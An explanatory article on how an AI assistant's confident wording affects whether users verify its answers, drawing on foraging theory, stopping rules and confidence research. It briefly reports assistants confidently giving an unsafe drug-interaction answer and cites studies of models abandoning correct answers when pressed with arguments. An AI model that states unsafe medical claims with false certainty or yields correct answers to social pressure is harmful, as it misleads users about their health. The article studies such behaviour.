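# How an AI assistant's confidence affects when users stop looking for independent information

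## What does it mean to stop checking an AI answer?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in written language. Its answers are often right, but a wrong one can read just as smoothly. Anyone who gets an answer therefore has to choose whether to act on it or look for other information first. Psychologists, information scientists and interface designers study that choice, and many worry that a confident answer leads people to stop looking too early.

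A patient who takes sertraline, a common antidepressant, might ask an AI assistant whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore back and be told, "Yes, you can safely take ibuprofen with sertraline." Such questions are common. *Nearly half of Americans use AI for health and medication advice* (Sunil, 2026) takes its title from a survey finding, though SingleCare, the company behind the survey, has a commercial interest in the subject. The assistant's reply is wrong. *Can I take Ibuprofen lysine and Sertraline together?* (Patient.info, 2026) explains that the combination raises the risk of internal bleeding, because sertraline lowers the serotonin that blood platelets need to stick together, while ibuprofen interferes with clotting and can irritate the stomach lining.

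The patient, who knows none of this, can take the tablet or ask the assistant again. The patient can also open any link in the reply, search the web, read the leaflet in the box or phone a pharmacist. A search might lead to the NHS page *Cautions with other medicines*, which names sertraline among the medicines to mention to a doctor before starting ibuprofen. The same page lists paracetamol as safe to take with ibuprofen, so it would confirm a "yes" for a patient who had asked about that pair.

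Independent verification means checking an answer against evidence that does not come from the assistant that gave it. The leaflet, the pharmacist and the NHS page all qualify. A cited link qualifies only if the patient opens it and compares the page with the answer. Checking a cited link is arguably a weaker test than the patient's own search, because the assistant chose the page and may have left out others that disagree. A second assistant also qualifies, but it may have been trained on the same web pages and repeat the same mistake.

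### Why "are you sure?" is not a check

Asking the same assistant again doesn't give the user an independent source, even though it feels like checking. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". He discussed someone who tries to confirm a remembered train time by calling the timetable to mind, and compared this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

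The comparison with a newspaper is imperfect because an assistant may give a different answer the second time. *Certainty robustness* (2026) lists four things that can follow the question "Are you sure?": the model keeps a right answer, drops a right answer, corrects a wrong one or repeats a wrong one. The patient sees only whether the answer changed. How much the patient can learn from that depends on how much more often the assistant keeps right answers than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of its answers are right, and that it keeps 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. An answer it keeps is then right 82% of the time, only slightly above the original 80%. If it changes its answer, the original is still twice as likely to have been right as wrong.

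AI models can repeat wrong answers and abandon right ones. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) took 81 wrong answers that a small open model had already repeated once. Further re-asking corrected two of them and a fresh chat corrected none, whereas supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, but the patient would need to know the answer already to do that. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven leading models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers when given an argument for a wrong option. An argument puts more pressure on a model than simply asking "are you sure?", and larger assistants may correct more of their errors than Tran's small models did. Still, whether an assistant repeats or changes its answer is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. Asking again can help if it prompts the assistant to find a web page, because the patient can then check the answer against that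 page.

### Obtaining an answer and checking one

Most people who stop searching after an AI answer have at least one good reason to stop, because they were looking for an answer and now have one. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) uses a 1993 model of information seeking by Ellis, Cox and Hall, which lists eight separate behaviours, including extracting (picking out the relevant information) and verifying (checking that it is correct). An assistant does most of the extracting, so a drop in the number of searches doesn't show whether people verify less.

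Suppose a patient without an assistant would open three web pages, one to find an answer and two to confirm it. With an assistant, the patient opens two pages, both to test the reply. Page visits fall by a third, but the patient checks as much as before. A less careful patient would open one page without an assistant and believe it. With an assistant, this patient opens no pages, but checking has not fallen because the patient would not have checked the web page's answer either.

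In practice, searching for an answer and checking it overlap. Someone who scans a page of search results also sees several titles and snippets, and may notice that two sites disagree. This small check takes no extra effort, and people lose it when they read a single written answer instead. So some of the drop in searching may also be a drop in checking. The cleanest comparison counts what people consult after they have a first answer, wherever it came from, though it leaves out anything they noticed while looking for that answer.

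### Confidence, trust, agreement and accuracy

People use "trusting AI" loosely to cover at least five things. Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty that an answer conveys through words, numbers or visual marks. User confidence is how sure a person feels of the answer they are about to give or act on. Trust is a more general attitude towards the assistant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes it as the expectation that a system will help its user when the situation is uncertain, and contrasts it with reliance, which an observer can see in what the user does. Agreement means that the person's final answer matches the assistant's. Accuracy means that an answer is right, and it matters whether that answer is the assistant's or the person's.

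Any two of these can come apart, as variations on the medicine question show.

| Pair | How they can come apart |
|---|---|
| Expressed confidence and user confidence | The reply is a flat "yes", but the patient half remembers a warning and feels unsure. |
| Expressed confidence and trust | The reply is full of hedges, and the patient still thinks the assistant very dependable. |
| Expressed confidence and agreement | The reply is a flat "yes", and the patient decides that the answer is no. |
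| Expressed confidence and accuracy | The reply is a flat "yes", and it is wrong. |
| User confidence and trust | The patient distrusts chatbots but feels sure, because a pharmacist once gave the same answer. |
| User confidence and agreement | The pharmacy is closed and the back hurts, so the patient goes along with the reply while doubting it. |
| User confidence and accuracy | The patient feels certain that the combination is harmless. |
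| Trust and agreement | The patient generally trusts the assistant but rejects this reply after reading the leaflet. |
| Trust and accuracy | The patient thinks little of the assistant, which on this occasion gives the correct warning. |
| Agreement and accuracy | The patient accepts the wrong "yes", and so agrees with the assistant and is mistaken. |

People can also feel sure of a wrong answer after looking up a real question. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) asked 22 people whether traction helps low back pain, before and after they looked it up with web search, a chatbot or both. Average confidence rose from about 2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while the share of right answers fell from 59% to 14%. Most participants used both tools, so we can't tell which one misled them.

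Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Overreliance is a behavior that need not come from trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. Skipping a check is separate from both errors. A patient can skip it without overrelying if the answer happens to be correct, and can overrely despite checking if a misleading page leads them to accept the AI's wrong answer.

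More checking is not always better, since each check takes time and many would only confirm correct answers. Selective checking, or checking wrong answers more often than right ones, helps most. It can be measured as the share of wrong answers a person checks minus the share of right answers they check. For example, an assistant might give 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, to two people who each check 30. The first picks at random and so checks about 6 wrong answers and 24 right ones, which is 30% of each and a difference of zero. The second checks 14 wrong answers and 16 right ones, or 70% against 20%, a difference of 50 percentage points. With the same number of checks, the second person has the chance to catch more than twice as many errors.

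People cannot tell in advance which answers are wrong, so they need some cue. The assistant's expressed confidence could be that cue if it were well calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence were right.

### Two suspected effects

The worry about confident answers is that when an answer sounds certain, the user feels sure and stops looking for other information. Either step may not happen. A patient may read a confident answer and remain doubtful, or feel sure and still phone the pharmacist because a mistake could cause a bleed. Having any answer at all may also be enough to make someone stop looking, however it sounds.

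An AI answer may affect checking in two ways, which need separate tests. The presence effect is the change in checking caused by having an AI answer at all. The wording effect is the change caused by how certain the answer sounds, with its content held fixed. To look for a wording effect, a researcher might show some people "Yes, you can safely take ibuprofen with sertraline" and others "I think you can take ibuprofen with sertraline, but I'm not certain", then count how many people in each group consult another source.

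Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people consult another source after finding an answer on a web page, 45 do so after a cautious AI answer, and 40 after a confident one. The drop from 60 to 45 is a presence effect, measured with cautious wording, and the drop from 45 to 40 is a wording effect. A researcher who compared only the web page with the confident answer would find 20 fewer checks and might attribute them all to tone, although softer wording would restore only five. If the presence effect were five and the wording effect 15, softer wording would restore most of the lost checks. The practical advice to makers of assistants therefore depends on which effect is larger.

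Both effects are hard to isolate. The presence effect depends heavily on the comparison group. People with no answer must search to get one, which again confuses obtaining an answer with checking it, whereas people who read the same sentence in a leaflet differ from the AI group only in where the answer came from. The wording effect is hard to isolate because changing the wording can also change the content. A cautious version that ends "ask your pharmacist first" contains an instruction to check, so extra checking after it may only show that people follow instructions. Wording can also change fluency, meaning how easily a text is read and understood whether or not it is true, because a hedged sentence tends to be longer and may be harder to read.

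### What clicks, logs and self-reports can show

A click on a cited link shows that someone opened the page, but not that they read the relevant line or wanted to test the answer rather than learn more about the topic. The absence of a click proves even less, since a patient, for example, may have read a leaflet instead.

Logs of searches and page visits capture more of the checking people do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had participants install a browser extension that recorded the addresses of the pages they visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help. The researchers preferred this to asking participants after every question, which could tire them and would miss whatever they chose not to mention. The log also separated visits to other AI tools from visits to ordinary websites, which matters if a second chatbot is a weaker check. But the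 extension recorded only which tab was active, not what people did inside it, and participants could remove addresses from the record. Such a log would also miss a search on a phone or a check against memory.

Self-reports can supply the missing purpose, because only the patient can say that they opened the NHS page because the answer looked doubtful. But self-reports can also include behaviours that are not independent verification. In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a rating from the chatbot itself counts as checking, along with looking for information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. People may also describe checks they only intend to make. Mittal and her co-authors coded diary entries that expressed an intention to verify separately from entries that described consulting another source.

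People may also misremember whether they checked an answer. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues compared what people said about their digital media use with logs of that use, and found only a moderate correlation across 106 results. They studied media use in general, but there is little reason to expect people to remember a brief check of an answer any better.

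To measure selective checking, a researcher also needs to know which answers were wrong. This is easy in an experiment, because the experimenter can plant the errors. A company that counts clicks on millions of real answers usually doesn't have this information, so it can report how often people opened a source but not whether they did so when the answer was wrong.

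## When does it pay to stop searching?

In the 1970s, biologists worked out how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on. Information scientists later applied the same mathematics to people looking for information. This mathematics provides a standard for judging when it is sensible to stop searching, and it may help explain why an AI answer could lead even a sensible person to stop early.

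### How long to stay with one source

A bear eats quickly at a fresh berry bush, more slowly as the bush empties, and not at all while walking to the next one. Under the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the bear does best to leave when its feeding rate at the bush falls to the average rate it can achieve across the whole area, including walking time. The usability consultant Nielsen, in *Information Foraging Theory*, describes a 1977 test in which great tits had to open lidded cups to reach mealworms. Lids that were harder to open stood in for a longer journey between feeding places, and the birds stayed longer at cups with those lids, as the theorem predicts.

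In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995) applied the theorem to people searching document collections. In their information foraging theory, a source such as a web page is a "patch", finding and opening the next source is travel, and useful information is food. They suspected that gains usually diminish in document searches too, partly because relevant documents repeat one another.

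Let g(t) be the useful information a reader has gained after t seconds on a page, and let T be the travel time to the next page. If all pages are alike, each one takes t + T seconds, so the reader gains information at an average rate of g(t)/(t + T). That average is highest when the reader leaves at the moment when

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T)

Here g′(t) is the marginal gain, the rate at which the reader is still learning from the page. Staying raises the average while the marginal gain is above it and lowers the average once the marginal gain falls below.

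Suppose each page holds 10 units of useful information, and a reader gains g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/60)) units in t seconds, or about 6.3 in the first minute and 2.3 in the second. If travel between pages takes 30 seconds, the reader gains the most per minute by leaving each page after about 51 seconds, with 5.8 units. That averages 4.2 units a minute, compared with 3.4 for leaving after 20 seconds and 3.5 for staying two minutes. If travel takes only 5 seconds, the best leaving time drops to about 23 seconds. The reader then takes only 3.2 units from each page but averages 6.8 a minute. By this measure, a reader who leaves two-thirds of a page's useful information behind may be making the best use of their time.

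A reader also has to choose the next page before seeing it, judging from cues such as a link's title. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, call these cues information scent. A strong scent draws people to a source, and a weak one gives them a reason to look elsewhere.

### Tests on web users

Fu and Pirolli (2007) tested these ideas with *SNIF-ACT*, a computer simulation of a web user. It estimates a link's scent from how often the words in the link appear near the words in the user's goal in large collections of text. For someone looking for cancer treatments, for example, a link containing "patient" and "dose" has a strong scent. The simulation becomes more likely to go back when the links on a page have a weaker scent than those on earlier pages.

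The first version predicted which links people chose fairly well. Scent also fell on average just before people left a site, as the theory predicts, but the researchers recorded few departures and the fall was far from statistically significant (p = 0.56). They tested a second version against records of 74 people doing set tasks on two websites. It accounted for 73% of the variation in how often people went back from each page on one site, and 80% on the other. These are good fits, but the researchers left out the least-visited 30% of pages, and participants were told not to use the sites' search boxes.

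So people tend to turn back when the links in front of them look unpromising. The tests don't show that people leave at the best possible moment, and the second simulation fitted better partly because it picked a good-enough link instead of comparing them all. The tests also don't show that people leave when a page is wrong. Scent, as the simulation defines it, measures relevance. A page that wrongly calls ibuprofen safe with sertraline uses the same words as a page with the correct warning, so the links to both could have equally strong scent.

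*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) presents a newer model, for lists of search results. The searcher stops when the best find so far is better, by a large enough margin, than what the searcher has come to expect from the rest of the list. For a given query, this margin predicted stopping better than the quality of the best find alone. An answer the searcher already has counts as a find in this model, so an AI answer that seems much better than the links below it could end a search before the searcher opens any of them.

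### What an assistant changes

An AI answer delivers most of its apparent value at once, and asking another question takes only seconds. Suppose an answer also holds 10 units, but the reader absorbs them six times as fast as from a web page and needs 5 seconds to type another question. The reader then does best to move on after about 9 seconds, which gives an average of 25 units a minute. A web page in the earlier example never yields more than 10 units a minute, even in the first second of reading. A reader with plenty of questions left would therefore do best never to open a web page, even if opening it took no time.

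A cited link is even less attractive. The assistant has already summarised the page, so a reader might expect one new unit of information from it instead of 10, even if the page is highly relevant.

These calculations apply to a long run of questions. The patient who asks only about ibuprofen has no next question, so they must weigh opening the leaflet against other uses of those minutes. They may still stop, but the theorem alone can't determine when.

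If each answer counts as a patch, the theorem predicts that people will make shorter visits but stay with the same assistant, because a user who leaves one answer quickly usually goes to another answer from that assistant. Nielsen explains that asking again takes almost no effort, while leaving for the open web takes much more. Moving on quickly therefore brings the user no closer to independent verification.

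Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024), in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging*, instead treat the whole chat as one patch that grows with each question. A chatbot user, unlike someone looking at search results, may not realise that a better or conflicting answer is available elsewhere. The user also has no link titles to help judge the next answer before it arrives. Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour suggest that users rely instead on trust, built from past experience and reputation. Their paper is a thought experiment, and they present these ideas as hypotheses to test. Another of their hypotheses is that asking a chatbot is not effortless, because writing a good prompt takes more work than typing keywords into a search engine.

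Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that foraging is becoming the wrong comparison, and that people who use generative AI are more like farmers, who plant a prompt and then shape what grows from it. The work shifts from travelling between sources to improving one answer, which includes "weeding" out false claims and invented citations. They expect farming to replace much of today's foraging, though they base this on argument and earlier studies rather than a new experiment. Weeding could preserve independent verification, but only if the user compares the answer with something outside the chat. Asking the assistant to find its own mistakes does not meet that condition.

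Leaving the assistant also takes more effort for some people than for others. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) examines how blind people who use screen readers solve technical problems. In online accessibility forums, they struggled with vague link labels, poor search tools and replies mixed up with quoted text. When travel time is long and the next source is poor, as it is for these users, the theory predicts that people will stay longer with the assistant. A blind user might therefore skip a check that a sighted person would make, even if both trusted the answer equally.

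### What one check is worth

Foraging models count new information, and a successful check may provide none. The patient who phones a pharmacist and hears the same answer again has learned no new fact about the drugs, but the call may still have been worth making. Pirolli and Card allowed for this in principle. They argued that the value of information depends on the task it serves, and often lies in a better outcome for that task. For a single check, an ordinary expected-value calculation gives the size of that improvement. A check pays if

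p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check corrects a wrong answer, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose someone about to buy a $50 concert ticket asks an assistant whether the seller gives refunds, and the assistant says yes. If the answer is wrong and the buyer can't go, they lose the $50. Reading the seller's terms would take a few minutes, which the buyer values at $2. With p = 0.10 and d = 0.8, the check is worth 0.10 × 0.8 × $50 = $4, so it pays. If the assistant's confident wording lowers the buyer's estimate of p to 0.03, the check seems worth only $1.20, and the buyer skips it. The buyer's decision changes at p = 0.05, where the check is worth exactly $2.

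Whether skipping the check is a mistake depends on how often such answers are actually wrong. Checking 100 of them costs $200. If 10% are wrong, checking prevents $400 of losses, so the buyer who skips it is worse off. If only 3% are wrong, checking prevents $120 of losses, so skipping it is better. A confident answer that leads people to check less does them no harm on average if the confidence is well calibrated.

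Skipping a check can also be rational when an answer is quite likely to be wrong. At the original 10% error rate, a $2 check is worth only 80 cents if $10 is at stake. If $50 is at stake but the only available check is a second assistant that would correct 30% of the errors, the check is worth $1.50, which is still less than the $2 it costs.

The formula also shows where confident wording should matter most. With the same d and c, a fall in the felt error rate from 10% to 3% changes the decision only if the loss is between $25 and about $83. At either error rate, a sensible person would skip the check below that range and make it above that range. If a bleed cost the patient the equivalent of $5,000, a $2 phone call would be worth making unless the chance of error were below 1 in 2,000. Few people would probably become that sure because of an assistant's tone. However, the patient may not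 know that a bleed is possible, and a flat "you can safely take ibuprofen" gives no hint of the risk, so it can lower the patient's estimate of L as well as p.

The same arithmetic can separate the presence effect from the wording effect. Before asking the assistant, the ticket buyer might have had only a guess with a 50% chance of being wrong, which would have made looking up the terms worth $20. A cautious AI answer lowers that value to $4, and a confident one lowers it to $1.20. A buyer whose search would take $10 worth of time stops after either answer, while one whose search would take $2 worth stops only after the confident one. Which effect is larger in practice therefore depends on how many people are in each position. Part of the fall from $20 to $4 is harmless, because the buyer no longer needs to search for a first answer.

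Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour hypothesize, much as this formula implies, that people put more effort into judging an answer's accuracy when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) analyses AI agents that must decide whether to add another tool, and proves that relevance scores alone can't determine the right choice when tools differ in cost. Similarly, a person deciding whether to check an answer learns only p from even a perfectly calibrated "90% sure", and still has to supply the other three numbers.

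The formula leaves out the chance that a check does harm. In the back-pain study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, looking things up made people more confident but less often correct. Suppose reading the ticket terms has a 5% chance of turning a correct belief into a wrong one, with the same $50 loss. This risk costs 0.90 × 0.05 × $50 = $2.25 on average, which reduces the benefit of checking from $4 to $1.75, so the check is no longer worthwhile. To justify a check, a person therefore needs a reliable source as well as a reason for doubt.

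### When the gain is not real

The main objection to applying foraging theory here is that the forager in the model perceives its gains correctly. A bear that eats a berry gets the energy, but a person who reads a false answer only feels that they have learned something. If two assistants write equally well, but one is wrong 2% of the time and the other 20%, their answers produce the same feeling of gain, so a model based on that feeling predicts that people will move on from both at the same moment.

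Nielsen compares readers who judge an answer by its fluent prose and footnotes to seabirds that eat plastic. Algae growing on floating plastic give off the chemical that leads some seabirds to krill, and the species that hunt by this smell were nearly six times more likely to have swallowed plastic. In his view, fluent prose and footnotes used to be a fair guide to quality because they took effort to produce, but AI can now produce them with almost no effort. The comparison fits invented citations well but correct, well-written answers poorly, because in those answers the signs of quality are accurate.

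Foraging theorists have allowed for imperfect knowledge. Pirolli and Card said that their models describe what a good strategy would be and do not assume that people are perfectly rational. Fu and Pirolli dropped the assumption that a forager knows the whole environment, and had their simulation learn from each link it read. But this learning corrects misjudgments about which links are relevant, which people can recognize when a promising link leads to an irrelevant page. An assistant's false answer can be entirely relevant, and rereading it doesn't reveal the error. The same is true of a false web page, though a web searcher is more likely to come across another page that disagrees.

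One fix, proposed by Nielsen, is to count verification as part of the time it takes to use an AI answer. In the earlier example, an extra minute of verification per answer would cut the best achievable rate from 25 units a minute to about 6, slightly below the 6.8 a reader gets from web pages without checking them. The assistant's apparent advantage of almost four to one over the web therefore disappears once verification is counted. The comparison is harsh on the assistant because the web pages go unchecked, but it shows how much of an assistant's apparent speed can depend on skipping verification.

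A survey offers some evidence that people who know less about these hidden costs are more likely to use AI. In *Information Foraging With Generative AI*, Klein-Avraham, Jonas and colleagues (2026) used people's knowledge of AI's limitations to measure how well they understood its costs. Among regular users in Germany, everyone in the group that rated AI's benefits highest and knew least about its limitations used it for science-related information, compared with 63% of the group that knew most about the limitations. However, the first group had only 24 members, and the differences between groups in Israel were not significant. The survey also didn't ask about checking, so it can't show whether better-informed people verify more of the answers they get.

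Experience could in principle correct a mistaken estimate of p, just as a rat that falls ill hours after trying a new food avoids that flavour from then on. But a patient who takes ibuprofen with sertraline and has no bleed gets no such warning. The patient may reasonably but wrongly count the episode as another correct answer, and may then see less reason to check the next one.

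## How do people decide that they know enough?

Few people work out the value of checking an answer before deciding whether to do so. They rarely know how often an assistant is wrong or what they would find in another source, so they need a simpler rule for when to stop looking.

### The first good-enough answer

Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described a rule that requires neither number. Under this rule, called satisficing, a person sets an aspiration level, the standard an option has to meet, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. Simon's example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller accepts an offer of $16,000 and stops looking, even if a later buyer might have paid $25,000.

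A seller who knew more could do better. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. For example, a seller might get one offer a day, equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, and have to accept whatever comes on the last day. That last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the day before, the seller should refuse $10,000. A day earlier, waiting is worth about $16,700, so the seller should accept only $20,000. But the seller can calculate this only by knowing the odds of every future offer. Simon thought that real sellers start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

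The seller can read the price on each offer, but the patient who asks about ibuprofen can't see whether "yes" is correct. They have to apply their standard to something they can see, such as whether the reply addresses the question and sounds sensible, and a wrong answer can meet that standard as easily as a right one.

Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when people easily find satisfactory options, and to fall when they don't. If so, assistants that nearly always produce a decent answer should make users more demanding. That would discourage users from stopping early only if they came to demand evidence, and not just clearer or longer answers.

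### Five rules for ending a search

Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe (2007) sorted people's reasons for ending an online search into five rules. *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality* (Gerhart and Windsor, 2017) defines the rules and repeats the 2007 experiment. Neither experiment involved an AI assistant, so the last column below is inference.

| Rule | The search ends when | How a complete-looking AI answer could end it early (inference) |
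|---|---|---|
| Mental list | The person has found everything on a list made beforehand. | The patient wanted to know whether the tablets are safe together, how many to take and for how long, and the reply covers all three. |
| Single criterion | The person has looked into the one thing that matters to them. | The patient only wanted a yes or no, and the reply opens with "yes". |
| Magnitude threshold | The person has gathered what feels like enough information. | The reply runs to five paragraphs, which feels like plenty although it all comes from one source. |
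| Difference threshold | New information no longer adds anything. | The patient asks two follow-up questions and gets the same points in other words. |
| Representational stability | The person's overall picture of the matter stops changing. | Each further reply fits the same picture, in which the two drugs don't affect each other. |

A single reply can satisfy a mental list, a single criterion or a magnitude threshold. The difference threshold and representational stability take longer to satisfy, because people need to see more information before they can tell that nothing is changing. These two rules would protect a patient who read a leaflet next, but would give much less protection to one who kept asking the same assistant.

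The rule people use depends on how well they know what they are looking for. In the 2007 study, 115 students searched for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield, which they then had to draw from memory. About 55% used a mental list for both the television and the job, while 49% used a magnitude threshold for the map. When Gerhart and Windsor ran similar tasks with 124 students, the corresponding figures were 54%, 50% and 57%. A patient who has never heard of drug interactions is probably closer to the map task, because they don't know to check for bleeding and can only judge whether they have read enough.

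These percentages are rough because they rest on students' own explanations of why they stopped, and because the three people who classified the 2017 explanations often disagreed at first. The tasks also required students to find information but not to test it.

### Stopping at a chosen level of confidence

People may instead keep gathering evidence until they feel sure enough that an answer is right. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the mathematical version of this rule, the sequential test, in the 1940s. The person starts with some odds that an answer is right, updates them after each piece of evidence, and stops once they pass a limit chosen in advance. Rosenbaum et al. (2022) note that this rule gives the fastest decisions for a given level of accuracy.

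Take a yes-or-no question on which a person starts at even odds and consults independent sources that are each right 80% of the time. Such a source gives a "yes" four times as often when the true answer is yes (80%) as when it is no (20%). Each "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by four:

- one source: 4 to 1, or 80%
- two agreeing sources: 16 to 1, or 94%
- three agreeing sources: 64 to 1, or over 98%

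A source that disagrees divides the odds by four. Someone who wants to be 95% sure must therefore keep checking sources until one answer is three sources ahead of the other. This takes about five sources on average and leads to a wrong answer 1.5% of the time.

If the same person instead gets one AI answer that they treat as 95% reliable, the odds jump to 19 to 1, or exactly 95%, and they stop searching. If the assistant is really right only 80% of the time, this person will be wrong on one question in five while expecting to be wrong on one in twenty. They have applied the rule correctly to a wrong estimate of reliability. Someone who makes the opposite mistake, treating a 95% reliable assistant as 80% reliable, will search too long, consulting at least two more sources without needing any.

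Multiplying the odds works only if the sources make their mistakes independently. A website that copies another repeats its answer whether that answer is right or wrong, so the copy's agreement multiplies the odds by one and should leave the person 80% sure. Anyone who mistakes the copy for an independent source will instead feel 94% sure.

Partial copying falls in between. Suppose a second assistant repeats the first one's answer half the time and otherwise reaches its own, with 80% reliability. It will agree with a right answer 90% of the time and with a wrong one 60% of the time. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.5, which raises the person's confidence from 80% to 86%. A disagreement still lowers that confidence from 80% to 50%, as it would with a fully independent assistant, because it can happen only when the second assistant has not copied.

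### Evidence that confidence governs searching

In *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, Hausmann and Läge (2008) tested whether people stop looking for information at a chosen level of confidence. Twenty-two people bet play money on fictitious races between four horses. For each race they could buy up to seven tips, one at a time, for 30 francs each. Each tip showed how many of the tipster's last 100 predictions had been right. A winning bet paid 300 francs.

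The researchers used 51 races to estimate how reliable a first tip had to be for each person to stop there. This threshold ranged from 52% to 88% and averaged 73%. They then gave each person 20 more races, half with a first tip above that person's threshold and half with one below it. The estimates correctly predicted 91% of the decisions to stop or continue. So an answer that seems 75% likely to be right could be enough for one person and not for another. The bettors could see each tip's reliability on the screen, but users of an assistant usually have to guess how reliable an answer is, and the assistant's expressed confidence may influence their guess.

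Feeling sure and being right usually go together, so it's hard to tell which ends a search. Researchers can separate them by changing confidence without improving accuracy. Rahnev's *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* reviews many ways to do this. In one, people briefly see eight coloured shapes and judge whether they are redder or bluer on average. The task is hard when the average colour is close to the midpoint between red and blue, and also when the colours vary widely. Even when people do equally well on both kinds of display, they tend to feel less sure about the varied colours.

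Desender and colleagues used this difference to test whether confidence affects searching. Twenty people could ask for more information before they answered. They asked more often when they felt less sure, even though they were just as accurate. A replication with 50 people gave the same result.

In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) then deducted 1 point whenever people asked for a second, easier look. A right answer earned 5 points and a wrong one lost 5, so the second look was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. This time the two kinds of display produced no significant difference in confidence, so the study doesn't repeat the earlier test. But the researchers also recorded brain activity in the 15 people they analysed and, using only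 correct judgments, trained a program to tell confident judgments from unsure ones. The program then predicted, better than chance, when people would ask for a second look.

These experiments are good evidence that confidence itself affects searching, at least for split-second judgments of colour. The evidence from more familiar decisions is less clear. *Thinking without knowing* cites research in which consumers who felt more knowledgeable were less likely to use an educational website about home buying and mortgages, and spent less time on it if they did. Some of them may really have known more and needed the site less. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that there is little direct evidence on how distorted confidence affects searching, and a misleadingly confident AI answer would be a case of this.

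In an experiment in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people diagnosed diseases after receiving no relevant knowledge, a small amount or a larger amount. Those given a small amount sought further information about 15 percentage points less often than those given none, and 22 points less often than those given more. If a short AI answer works in the same way, people who have read one may search less than people who know nothing, a presence effect that could occur even if the answer doesn't sound especially confident.

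### A standard that falls with time

Hausmann and Läge treated each person's desired confidence as fixed. Ackerman (2013) argues in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving* that desired confidence falls the longer a person works on a problem. In an experiment, 44 students solved word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" ("apple"). They repeatedly rated their confidence in their best answer so far as they worked.

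Students generally grew more confident as they worked on a puzzle, yet they were least sure of the answers that had taken them longest. In the group that could also press a "don't know" button, students kept working when their confidence averaged 33% near the start of a puzzle, but they submitted answers with that same average confidence on the puzzles that took them longest. Hard puzzles leave people less sure, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why students submitted these answers instead of pressing "don't know". Another 40 students showed the same pattern on trick questions.

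Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov report in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving* that real-life web searching also fits this model. They used agreement among people in place of confidence, so this evidence is less direct.

If the same holds for AI answers, people who ask the assistant at the start of a search still have a high standard, so a hesitant reply may send them to another source while a confident reply does not. People who ask after half an hour of fruitless searching may accept either reply. The model therefore predicts that wording has a larger effect on people who start with the assistant. It also suggests that people who compare the reply with several web pages may accept less certainty as the minutes pass, and stop before the question is settled.

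### After a confident choice

Confidence can also change what people do with new evidence. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues, 2020), people watched a cloud of moving dots and said whether it was drifting left or right, and how sure they were. They then saw a second cloud before making a final choice. It always drifted in the same direction as the first, so anyone who had chosen wrongly had a good reason to switch.

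In the first of three studies, with 28 people, the researchers altered the dots in a way that raised confidence slightly without improving accuracy. People whose confidence rose more also had a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (r = −0.69). This correlation across people can't by itself show that confidence caused the difference, though it held after the researchers accounted for accuracy and speed. Brain recordings from 25 people in another of the studies were consistent with this. After confident choices, the brain responded more strongly to supporting evidence, and its response to contrary evidence largely disappeared.

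A confident person might therefore check an answer but gain little. If the concert-ticket buyer is so convinced that the check's chance of correcting a wrong answer falls from 80% to 40%, the check's value drops from $4 to $2, the same as its cost.

But the people watching the dots had made their own choices, and someone who has only read an AI answer may be easier to correct. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* describes the bias as starting once people commit to a judgment. If that applies to AI answers too, the patient should read the leaflet before deciding whether to believe the reply.

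### People who search too long

People also sometimes stop too late. In a second experiment by Hausmann and Läge, 36 people played the betting game, and for half the races they knew that the tips would come in order from most to least reliable. A second tip could not outweigh the first in these races, and the researchers found that buying more tips was never worth the cost. People still looked at more than one tip in 63% of the races. They won about €4,440 in play money on average, compared with the €5,430 they would have won by always following the first tip.

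Hausmann and Läge also cite a 2003 experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks that offered only two clues. After the stronger clue had pointed to an answer, 32% of participants sometimes went on to the weaker one, although it could not change the best choice. Hausmann and Läge suggest that people value confidence for its own sake. On this view, the bettors paid for reassurance, because a second tip that agreed with the first made them feel surer without changing their bet.

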